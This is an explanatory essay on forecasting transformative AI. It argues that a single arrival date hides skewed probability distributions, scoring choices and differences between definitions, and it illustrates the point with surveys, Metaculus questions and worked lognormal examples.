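# Why a single date is considered an inadequate forecast of transformative AI

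## What is an AI timeline, and who first objected to it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level. It can be a single year or a set of probabilities spread over many years, but the public often hears just one date. Surveys of researchers have produced timelines since 1972, and forecasting websites and mathematical models now produce them too.

Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies technology forecasting, objected in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) to forecasts that give only dates. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has since made a related complaint in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he told readers to hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, Ord had a list of fourteen mistakes that people make with timelines.

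### The vocabulary

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a very large scale, whether or not it can do everything people can.

Transformative AI and human-level AI could arrive at different times. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He places that threshold somewhere between the routine reorganisation of an industry and the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system might cross it while lacking common sense. Dafoe's examples include AI that is superhuman at hacking, surveillance or persuasion, any of which could arrive well before a machine that can apply lessons from one subject to another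 as a child does. A laboratory could also build a human-level system first, but if it cost too much to run, nothing outside the laboratory would change for a while.

The remaining terms describe the forecast itself, and they are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a forecaster in late 2026 holds these (invented) beliefs about when some level of AI will arrive:

| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
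| By the end of 2028 | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% |
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2031 | 6% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 19% |
| 2037 to 2070 | 40% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% |

The table roughly shows her probability distribution, meaning the probabilities she gives to all possible arrival years, including "never". Her median is 2036, because the rows down to that year add up to 50%. Her mode, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2030, though she would still bet more than ten to one against it. Her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2070, because she gives arrival a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2070. She has no average year, because "never" is not a number she can add to the others. If she were asked for a point forecast, which gives only one value, she could honestly offer either 2030 or 2036, and two people who heard different answers might think they had met different forecasters.

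### How a date became the usual product

The habit of polling experts for a date goes back to a *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), which reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. According to AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of development would be desirable but did not exist, and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

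Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level AI in the three decades after the poll. Gruetzemacher counted twelve more between 2006 and 2019. Seth Baum and colleagues polled experts at a conference on artificial general intelligence, most of whom expected human-level AI around the middle of the century or sooner. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by sometime between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in 2015 and got a median estimate of 45 years until human-level AI.

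The later surveys asked for more than a single year. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, which is enough to sketch a distribution, and then combined the individual curves. Yet people usually quote the middle number. Even Gruetzemacher, in a table comparing these surveys, gives each one a short conclusion under a heading that mentions median years.

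Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, let anyone watch the expected arrival date of AGI shift from month to month. Forethought's edition of *Broad Timelines* reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. A single number makes such a large change easy to see, which probably explains a good part of the format's appeal.

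The simplest modelling approach that Dafoe describes is to find a steady trend in an input to AI research, such as computing power per dollar, and extend it. He cites Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who found that the computing power behind leading AI systems had doubled about every three and a half months over five years. Dafoe says the approach depends on the trend continuing and on the input corresponding to outcomes that matter. To predict the year of human-level AI, the modeller must also guess how much computing power it would require.

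### Gruetzemacher's objection

People have doubted the dates for almost as long as they have been predicting them, and Michie had doubts in 1973. Dafoe opened his agenda with survey figures that gave AI about a 10% chance of outdoing all humans at all tasks within a decade and about a 25% chance within two. He then warned in a footnote that readers should not regard the figures as "especially reliable". The respondents were not experts in forecasting, and nobody had shown that they were calibrated, meaning that events to which they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. He still used the figures to argue that the subject deserved attention soon. Gruetzemacher appears to have been the first to object in print to the format of the forecasts rather than the quality of the numbers.

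Gruetzemacher calls forecasting transformative AI the primary task of the field. He considers forecasts "solely in the form of timelines" undesirable, where a timeline is a date by which people should expect transformative AI. He objects only to dates given on their own. His own method maps how some technologies lead to others and produces dated probabilities for the technologies on the map. He expects the map and its timelines together to satisfy people who work on AI strategy.

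The next sentence goes straight to the remedy without arguing for that position. The reasons for it are spread across the introduction, the literature review and the description of the framework.

Some objections concern the target. Human-level AI has no agreed definition and no definitive test, so observers will disagree about whether a machine has reached it. Gruetzemacher says this is partly because nobody knows how to build it. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his substitute, transformative AI, which he defines as any set of AI technologies with the potential to dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. "Potential" and "dramatically" are at least as open to dispute.

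Researchers don't know how to build human-level AI, so they also don't know which route will lead to it. It might come from one algorithm, from a combination of separate components, or from algorithms that themselves generate AI, an approach Jeff Clune had set out that same year. Each route would involve different technologies and different warning signs. Two forecasters who both say 2050 may have quite different routes in mind, which readers can't tell from the year alone. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for methods that use many kinds of information and account for a variety of possible paths.

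In Gruetzemacher's view, AI may well change society drastically even if it never matches human abilities. His extreme case is Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services, in which a large collection of specialised systems does the work that people usually imagine a single general machine doing. A planner who watched only the date for human-level AI could miss these effects. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, addressed this problem by replacing the usual single target with five levels of transformative AI. The lower levels, of narrow transformative AI, had the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. This is a modest improvement, since each level still gets a date, but it makes the forecasts firmest for the changes that people will have to deal with soonest.

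He also distrusts the experts who supply the numbers, and ranks their questionable reliability first among the shortcomings of long-range surveys. By his account, even superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, do no better than chance on events more than five years away. He cites a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that expert predictions about AI contradicted one another and were no better than those of non-experts. But he also cites studies in which statistical methods beat other ways of forecasting technology, with computers and autonomous systems among the most predictable subjects. He then notes a warning by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell that simply extending past trends will mislead, and does not settle which side is right about AI.

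The remaining reason is that people need forecasts to make decisions. Gruetzemacher sees this as the purpose of forecasting, and says decisions about AI depend on economic, political, social and resource-related factors as well as on technology. He says the weakness of his own map is its heavy focus on technology, so he adds scenario planning to it, in the form of three or four broad storylines that politicians could follow without training in forecasting.

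Part of this programme came from Dafoe, who had asked a year earlier for a map of technical possibilities. He wanted to know which transformative capabilities could emerge, in what order, and with what strategic properties, such as whether they would favour attack or defence. He also thought a rough estimate of when AI would cross the important thresholds, or in what order, would improve the map.

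Dafoe also wrote that if progress at some point becomes sudden and broad, most transformative capabilities will appear at nearly the same moment, and much of the work on sequences will have been unproductive. A single date would then capture most of what there is to know about timing. Dafoe reports serious disagreement about whether this will happen. Technological progress has tended to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven, which supports mapping the sequence of capabilities, but a general ability to reason might allow progress across many tasks at once. Anyone who rejects a single date because AI will arrive in stages is therefore taking a side in this disagreement.

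### Three different complaints

Gruetzemacher's reasons support three claims, and later critics of timelines tend to run them together.

One objection is that a date gives too little information. The forecaster in the table above knows a good deal that "2036" leaves out, and she could fix this by saying more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to people who had answered Grace and colleagues in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Over the same period, however, the 50% year for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The two comparisons are not based on the same group of respondents, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the headline year would conclude that researchers had become more cautious all round.

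A separate claim is that a date is unreliable, because the forecaster may not know what she claims to know. Giving a full distribution doesn't solve this, since it rests on the same judgement as its median. If nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, her 10% for "after 2070, or never" is as much a guess as her median of 2036. Critics who press this claim hard have to apply it to ranges and maps as well, including the dated probabilities that Gruetzemacher's own method produces.

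The third claim is that a date is the wrong information for making decisions. If an infallible source told a government that transformative AI would arrive in March 2035, no range of dates could improve on that forecast. The government still would not know whether the change would begin with mass unemployment, a cyber-weapon or a flood of new medicines, or which company or country would control the system. But it would know how long it had, which is very useful for planning a power station or a ten-year research programme. The strength of this objection therefore depends on the decision being made.

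Because Gruetzemacher uses the word "solely", his claim, read strictly, is only that a date gives too little information. He does seem to distinguish accuracy from usefulness. When he discusses how to test his method, he writes that its timelines might be no more accurate than existing ones over short periods, and that the assessment would then also have to consider the method's effect on planning.

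## What does a single year leave out, and what does a distribution restore?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, is known for expecting advanced AI early. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

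Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had answered "in four years", almost everyone would have heard something like "between three and five years". They would have missed the 10% chance he gave to arrival within about a year and the 10% chance he gave to a wait of more than 25 years.

Ord's own distribution is wider. He forecasts a somewhat different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. The interval starts nine years before his median and ends 88 years after it, so the distribution is skewed to the right, with a long tail towards later dates. Kokotajlo's is skewed the same way, with three years before the median and more than twenty after it.

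### Why a delay can be longer than a head start

Transformative AI can't arrive before today, so if a forecaster expects it in 8 years, it can come at most 8 years early, but there is no limit to how late it can come.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress adds to the skew. Suppose that some level of AI needs 12 more units of progress and that researchers probably make 2 units a year, so the expected wait is 6 years. If they turn out to be twice as fast, the wait shrinks by 3 years to 3, but if they are half as fast, it grows by 6 years to 12. Acceleration makes the date even harder to predict. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, points out that when people try to predict an exponential, small changes in how fast things speed up can dramatically change when they happen.

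Work that comes in stages has a similar effect. Imagine that a milestone needs two stages in sequence, and that each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. One year is both the most likely and the median length of each stage, so a forecaster who adds up her best guesses will say two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%. There is a 48% chance that the project takes six years, because one stage takes five, and a 16% chance that it takes ten, because both do. Six years is therefore both the median and the mode for the whole project. Adding up the best guesses tends to give too low a total because a stage can take four years longer than her guess but can't take less time.

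In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project distinguishes the median date across all of a model's simulations from the date the model gives when every input is set to its own median. The group notes that the two dates can differ significantly, and a reader who sees one year on a model's front page may be looking at either.

Another reason is specific to AI. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time. If AI doesn't reach a milestone while investment is booming, the remaining progress may take much longer than it would have at the earlier pace.

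### Two forecasters with the same date

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both have a median of 8 years from now for the same milestone, but A is much less sure than B.

Suppose both distributions are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This is a natural first choice because when many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. A lognormal distribution is defined by its median, m, and its spread, σ (sigma), which measures uncertainty in multiples rather than in years. A's σ is 1.2, so about two-thirds of her probability lies within a factor of 3.3 of her median, between 2.4 and 27 years. B's σ is 0.4, so the same share of his probability lies within a factor of 1.5 of his median, between 5.4 and 12 years.

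| | Formula | A (σ = 1.2) | B (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | m | 8 years | 8 years |
| Mode | m × e^(−σ²) | 1.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Mean | m × e^(σ²/2) | 16.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 80% interval | m × e^(±1.28σ) | 1.7 to 37 years | 4.8 to 13.4 years |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | | 21% | under 1% |

Forecasters A and B give the same median year for the arrival of transformative AI. Yet A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it arrives within three years, while B puts the chance at less than one in a hundred. A government that needs three years to pass a law would want to know which of them is right, but it couldn't tell from the shared median that they disagree.

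A's mode, median and mean lie far apart because her uncertainty is symmetric in multiples of her median, not in years. Her median is 8 years, so she gives the same probability to the years from 4 to 8 as to the years from 8 to 16. The later span is twice as long, so its probability is spread more thinly. This puts the peak of her curve less than two years away, although she gives arrival by then only a 12% chance. Her mean is the average of all the possible waits, so very long waits raise it. A 1% chance of waiting a century adds as much to it as a 10% chance of waiting a decade. She thinks it 73% likely that AI will have arrived before her mean of 16.4 years. B's mode, median and mean lie within two years of one another, so it hardly matters which of them he quotes.

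Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on how the calendar is divided. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% during all later terms together. The next term is therefore the most likely, although the distribution still gives a 65% chance of arrival in some other term. Yet the most likely year, 2028, falls within the current term. Less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, so its probability per year was higher than the next term's (about 10%, against 9%) even though its total was lower.

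Many people took the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Why the date slips

Suppose four years pass without transformative AI arriving, and A and B learn nothing else in that time. A had given a 28% chance to arrival in those years, so she now has to drop that 28% and scale the remaining 72% up to 100%. Her new median is the year by which her original curve had reached 64% (the 28% plus half of the remaining 72%), which is about year 12.3. Her median was 8 years away at the start, and after four years of waiting it is 8.3 years away.

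A keeps saying "eight years" because her original distribution requires it, though to an impatient observer she seems to keep being wrong. She could have said on the first day that there was a 72% chance of her median slipping like this. She should not have started with a later date to avoid looking wrong, because that chance is balanced by a 28% chance that AI arrives within the four years, long before her median.

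B, by contrast, had given those four years only a 4% chance, so his median moves from year 8 to about year 8.2. If he said "year 12" four years later, the passage of time could not explain the change. He would have had to learn something new or discover that he had been too confident.

Waiting can also make a forecaster less certain. A's 80% interval was 35 years wide at the start. Four years later it runs from about year 5 to year 46, which is 41 years wide. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow the range for one of its milestones. The group replied that the range should narrow on average, but that it might become less confident if timelines came to look longer, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail.

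The same arithmetic partly explains changes in real forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. If his uncertainty had been as wide as A's, a year without AGI would have moved a median of mid-2027 to about mid-2028. Even that shift is generous, since it assumes he had given AGI a 22% chance of arriving during 2025. Most of the change must have had other causes. By his own account, he moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because he found an argument about benchmarks convincing. Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, moved from 2031 to 2033 that July partly because the group had corrected an error in its timelines model. A date may therefore slip because time has passed without AGI, because the forecaster has responded to evidence, or because the forecaster has corrected a mistake. Someone who has the old distribution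 can work out how much of the slip to expect from the passage of time alone.

Forecasters also move their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published soon after Ord's essay, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their medians for the same level of AI earlier by about a year and a half. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of that level of AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it isn't strictly comparable with the one in Ord's essay, but Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 clearly no longer represents what he thinks.

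### Which question a point forecast answers

If A has to give one number, her best answer depends on how someone will mark it.

If she loses a point for every year she misses by, in either direction, she should give her median. As long as more than half of her probability lies later than her answer, moving the answer a year later is more likely to reduce her loss than to increase it, and this advantage disappears at the median. If she loses the square of the miss instead, so that a 20-year miss loses four times as many points as a 10-year miss, she should give her mean, because squaring heavily penalizes answers that ignore very long waits. If she gets a prize only for naming the right year, she should give her mode. Depending on the scoring rule, she could honestly answer 2, 8 or 16 years with the same beliefs.

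The penalties for preparing too late and too early can also differ. A safety agency might decide that each year of being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of being ready too soon. Its best single date is then the 10th percentile, the year by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving. That is 1.7 years away on A's distribution and 4.8 years away on B's. So even though A and B agree on the median, their forecasts give this agency dates about three years apart.

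The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that anyone who asks for a single number should either say in advance how they will score it or specify which feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or the median. People who ask when AGI will arrive almost never do either. Ord suspects that academics hope a named year will be taken as a median, while most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

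### How to score a distribution

If forecasters A and B submit only a median, and both give the same year, they will miss by the same amount, so no outcome can show which of them forecast better. Their full distributions would show where they disagree, such as on the probability that transformative AI arrives by a particular deadline.

A's probability that transformative AI will arrive within three years is 20.7%, and B's is 0.7%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If AI does not arrive in that time, A scores 0.043 and B scores almost exactly zero, which is slightly better. If it does arrive, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.99, close to the worst possible score of 1.

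The logarithmic score is harsher. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If AI arrives within three years, A scores about 1.6 and B about 5. If it does not, A scores 0.23 and B 0.007. Forecasters have good reason not to call an event impossible, because if they give it zero probability and it happens, their score is infinite and no later forecast can offset it.

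Both scoring rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If A believes her 20.7%, she expects a Brier score of 0.16 from reporting it and 0.20 from copying B's answer to look more decisive.

Transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all. Suppose three years pass without it. B scores better, but A gave that outcome a 79% chance, so the result is weak evidence against her. To learn which of them forecasts better, someone would have to score them on many questions, most of them about nearer and smaller events.

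### How to mix several experts

Readers usually see several forecasts at once and want to combine them. The simplest method is to average the experts' probabilities for each year, giving more weight to experts they trust more. Averaging the dates instead can give a badly wrong answer.

Let C have a median of 3 years and D a median of 20, both with B's narrow spread. The average of their medians is 11.5 years. Yet C thinks AI will almost certainly have arrived by then, and D thinks it will probably take several more years. Averaging their probabilities instead preserves this disagreement, which any single date would hide. The combined curve has two humps, with less than 5% on the whole stretch from year 8 to year 12. Even its median, a little before year 8, falls in the dip between the humps.

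Real experts' forecasts overlap more than those of C and D. Ord shows three distributions from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differ widely, but the curves overlap a good deal and have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks a simple mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. Between 2023 and Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's curve moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, which gives the mixture some support, although three people are too few to prove much.

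A mixture of forecasts depends on whose forecasts it includes. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi put the chance below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts of this kind are far too fast, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real-work tasks than the forecasts imply. A mixture of the first two forecasts would give a much earlier date than a mixture of all three. Lifland's group and Zvi were also responding to the same new report, so their views are not independent. Adding more people who had read it would make the mixture look more reliable without adding much information.

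One forecaster can mix methods in the same way. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would take over coding by following three separate trends: how much AI speeds up software engineers, how long a coding task it can complete, and how much revenue the leading AI company earns. Each member of the group chose weights for the methods, and a model combined the results. The three dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The group acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

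### How to record "never"

A's lognormal curve assumes that AI will arrive eventually. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that it never will, and her curve describes only the other 90%, her median moves from 8 years to 9.5. Her 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because the probability that AI has arrived never reaches 90%. She also no longer has a finite mean. If she gave "never" more than 50%, she would have no median year.

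A forecaster can avoid confusion by giving the probability that transformative AI ever arrives separately from the distribution of dates if it does. Readers then know whether "median 8 years" includes the chance of "never". A single row for "after 2070, or never" is easy to fill in, but it groups someone who expects transformative AI in 2080 with someone who thinks it impossible.

No one can observe that transformative AI never arrives, so no one can score a forecast of "never" directly. A forecaster can instead submit the probability that it will not have arrived by a fixed year, such as 2050 or 2100. Her probability of "never" should also rise as years pass without arrival. After four such years, A's 10% becomes about 13%, only because the possible arrival dates in those years have been ruled out.

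### Where ranges go wrong

Distributions have problems of their own, which are easiest to see in the tails. B's 80% interval of 4.8 to 13.4 years looks reasonable, but his lognormal curve also implies that the chance of arrival within the next year is about one in ten million. Nobody knows enough about AI to be that confident. B probably didn't mean to be either, since he chose only a middle and a spread, and the tail probability followed from the lognormal formula.

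B can correct this by admitting that his whole approach might be mistaken. If he gives 95% of the weight to his own curve and 5% to A's, his median stays at 8 years, and the chance of arrival within a year rises to about one in 500. That figure is still rough, and he should say so, but he is no longer claiming knowledge he doesn't have.

In 2026, new evidence tested the tail of Kokotajlo's distribution. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. One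 such surprise doesn't refute a distribution, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and METR's estimate has a wide margin (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate). Still, the group looked for what was wrong with the model rather than treating the surprise as bad luck.

Some people object to giving probabilities at all, but even a rough probability is useful. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update asked why Kokotajlo's probability of arrival by the end of 2027 had gone from 25% to 23%, another reader replied that the change was not meaningful, because the event has no precedent and nobody has a distribution for it. This reader wrote that the odds were still two coin tosses, as they had been before. The complaint about two percentage points is fair, and forecasters would lose little by rounding. But "two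 coin tosses" is itself a probability. It is very different from B's answer about the next three years, and a planner would act differently depending on which they believed.

A very wide interval, by contrast, can seem to contain too little information. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a smart policymaker, who replies that this amounts to having no idea when transformative AI will arrive. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though he thinks it undersells the information in the distribution. His own interval of 3 to 100 years seems even less informative, but it gives only the ends of his distribution. He also puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. Someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over the next century would put it at one in twenty. That difference is large enough to matter to anyone deciding whether to prepare now.

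Scoring also discourages vagueness, because a forecaster who spreads her probability over many years can give only a little to each. B gave year 8 about three times as much probability as A did, so B gets the better logarithmic score if AI arrives then, while A gets the better score if it arrives in year 2 or year 20. A minister with money for only one programme can't choose it from a distribution alone, because she also has to decide how much she cares about being ready early, and no forecast of timing can settle that.

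The choice of curve can add assumptions that nobody stated. Katja Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points, but still had to decide how to fill in the values between and beyond them. The lognormal shape used for A and B is also a choice, and it doesn't fit Ord's forecast very well. He gives a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 50% chance within 12. A lognormal curve through those two points reaches 90% after 48 years, but Ord's own figure is 100. For Kokotajlo, a lognormal curve through his rounded 10% and 50% points, 1 year and 4 years, reaches 90% after 16 years, but his own figure was more than 25. Anyone who had rebuilt these distributions by fitting a lognormal curve to the 10% and 50% points would have cut off much of the tail without noticing.

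Forecasters can guard against this by publishing the percentiles they chose, naming the curve they used to fill in the rest, and checking which conclusions still hold with a different curve. They can also treat a model's output as one piece of evidence among several. Brendan Halstead did so in the AI Futures Project's August update, where the model gave a 70% chance that AI would take over coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

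Such corrections also involve guesswork, because unknown errors can lie in either direction. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder. He chose 2030 instead, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked closer to the truth. By November he expected AI to take over all AI research, including coding, in 2027.

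## What event is the date supposed to mark?

Two forecasters can agree on every probability and still expect different futures if they have different events in mind. Surveys of AI researchers show how much the choice of event matters, because their designers asked different groups from the same population similar questions.

### Every task or every job

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a 2016 survey. The survey asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and a 50% chance of full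 automation of labor within 122 years.

The answers about single jobs are just as hard to reconcile with the answers about tasks. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be able to do every job. But respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, and did not expect them to be able to do an AI researcher's job for 109 years.

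The gap has appeared in every later round of the survey. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). For the 2016 survey, its date for every job is slightly earlier than the original 122 years implies. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio on a survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

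Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier, while their forecast for when it could do every job moved 28 years later. A reader could therefore conclude that researchers had become more optimistic or less optimistic over those years, depending on which question they looked at.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. They answered the question about jobs after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that are harder to picture when considering "every task". In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues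 (2024) add that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind, and that some respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

At the 10% level the gap is much smaller in years. The 2023 forecasts reached a 10% probability in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every job. But the wait for every job is between three and four times as long as the wait for every task at both the 10% and 50% levels. The choice of event therefore moves the date by about ten years for a planner who worries mainly about early arrival, and by about seventy for one who plans around the median.

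A seemingly small change in the threshold can also move the date by decades. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, respondents judged that machines could already do about a fifth of the tasks that people are paid to do. Their median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. On these figures, going from 90% to 99% takes another 25 years, as long as going from about 20% to 90%.

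### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Even when the event is fixed, the form of the question changes the forecast. A forecaster can give the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, or the probability that it will happen within the next 20 years. The form should make no difference, because both answers are points on the same probability curve.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. The first group gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 17 years, while the second group gave the same chance within 34 years.

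The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. If the survey had used only the first form, the date would have been about 2040, and with only the second it would have been about 2057. Equal weighting is a reasonable compromise because Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form gives more accurate forecasts, but it produces a date that neither group gave.

The effect also appeared in other years. In a regression on the 2016 answers, Grace and colleagues found that people asked for years gave median waits about 29% shorter than people asked for probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* found a difference of 57% in its 2019 survey. When the analysis included both the respondents' backgrounds and the features of the survey, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of how long people expected to wait.

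A change in a survey's answers can still be informative if the wording stays the same from one round to the next. In 2023, even the group with the longer estimate gave 34 years, down from the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022. But dates from different surveys are not comparable until someone has checked how each one worded the question.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms try to avoid this ambiguity by specifying what would count as the event. Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. On 26 July 2026, its users' forecasts stood at August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

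For the 2028 question, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level once required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
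- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The 2032 question sets harder conditions:

- a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, who can send images and audio as well as text;
- the assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- an average of 90% on a large collection of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
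- correct first answers to 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview.

Both questions also require one unified system, so that a company can't meet the criteria by combining a separate chess engine, chatbot and robot arm.

AI systems now do very well on exams and programming problems of this kind, so the robot and longer conversation requirements probably account for most of the four years between the two dates. Few people who ask when AGI will arrive have the model car task in mind. The conditions are easy to check, but a system could meet all of them without changing much, and one that failed the model car task could still transform software, science or war.

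The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, uses a more demanding definition: AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. That is 18 years later than Metaculus's 2032, but nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the gap reflects different views about AI, because the two groups are made up of different people and the Metaculus question depends on what a robot can do, while the panel's excludes physical jobs.

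### Why the definitions come apart

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected definitions of AGI from the people building it. OpenAI has defined it both as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans and as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said it must have *all* the cognitive capabilities humans have. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, defines it by whether a system can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data.

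In *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, Toner expects that AI could meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another. AI has become superhuman at some things while remaining poor at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. People once thought they could ignore the differences between definitions, because AI would have met them all at about the same time if it had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person.

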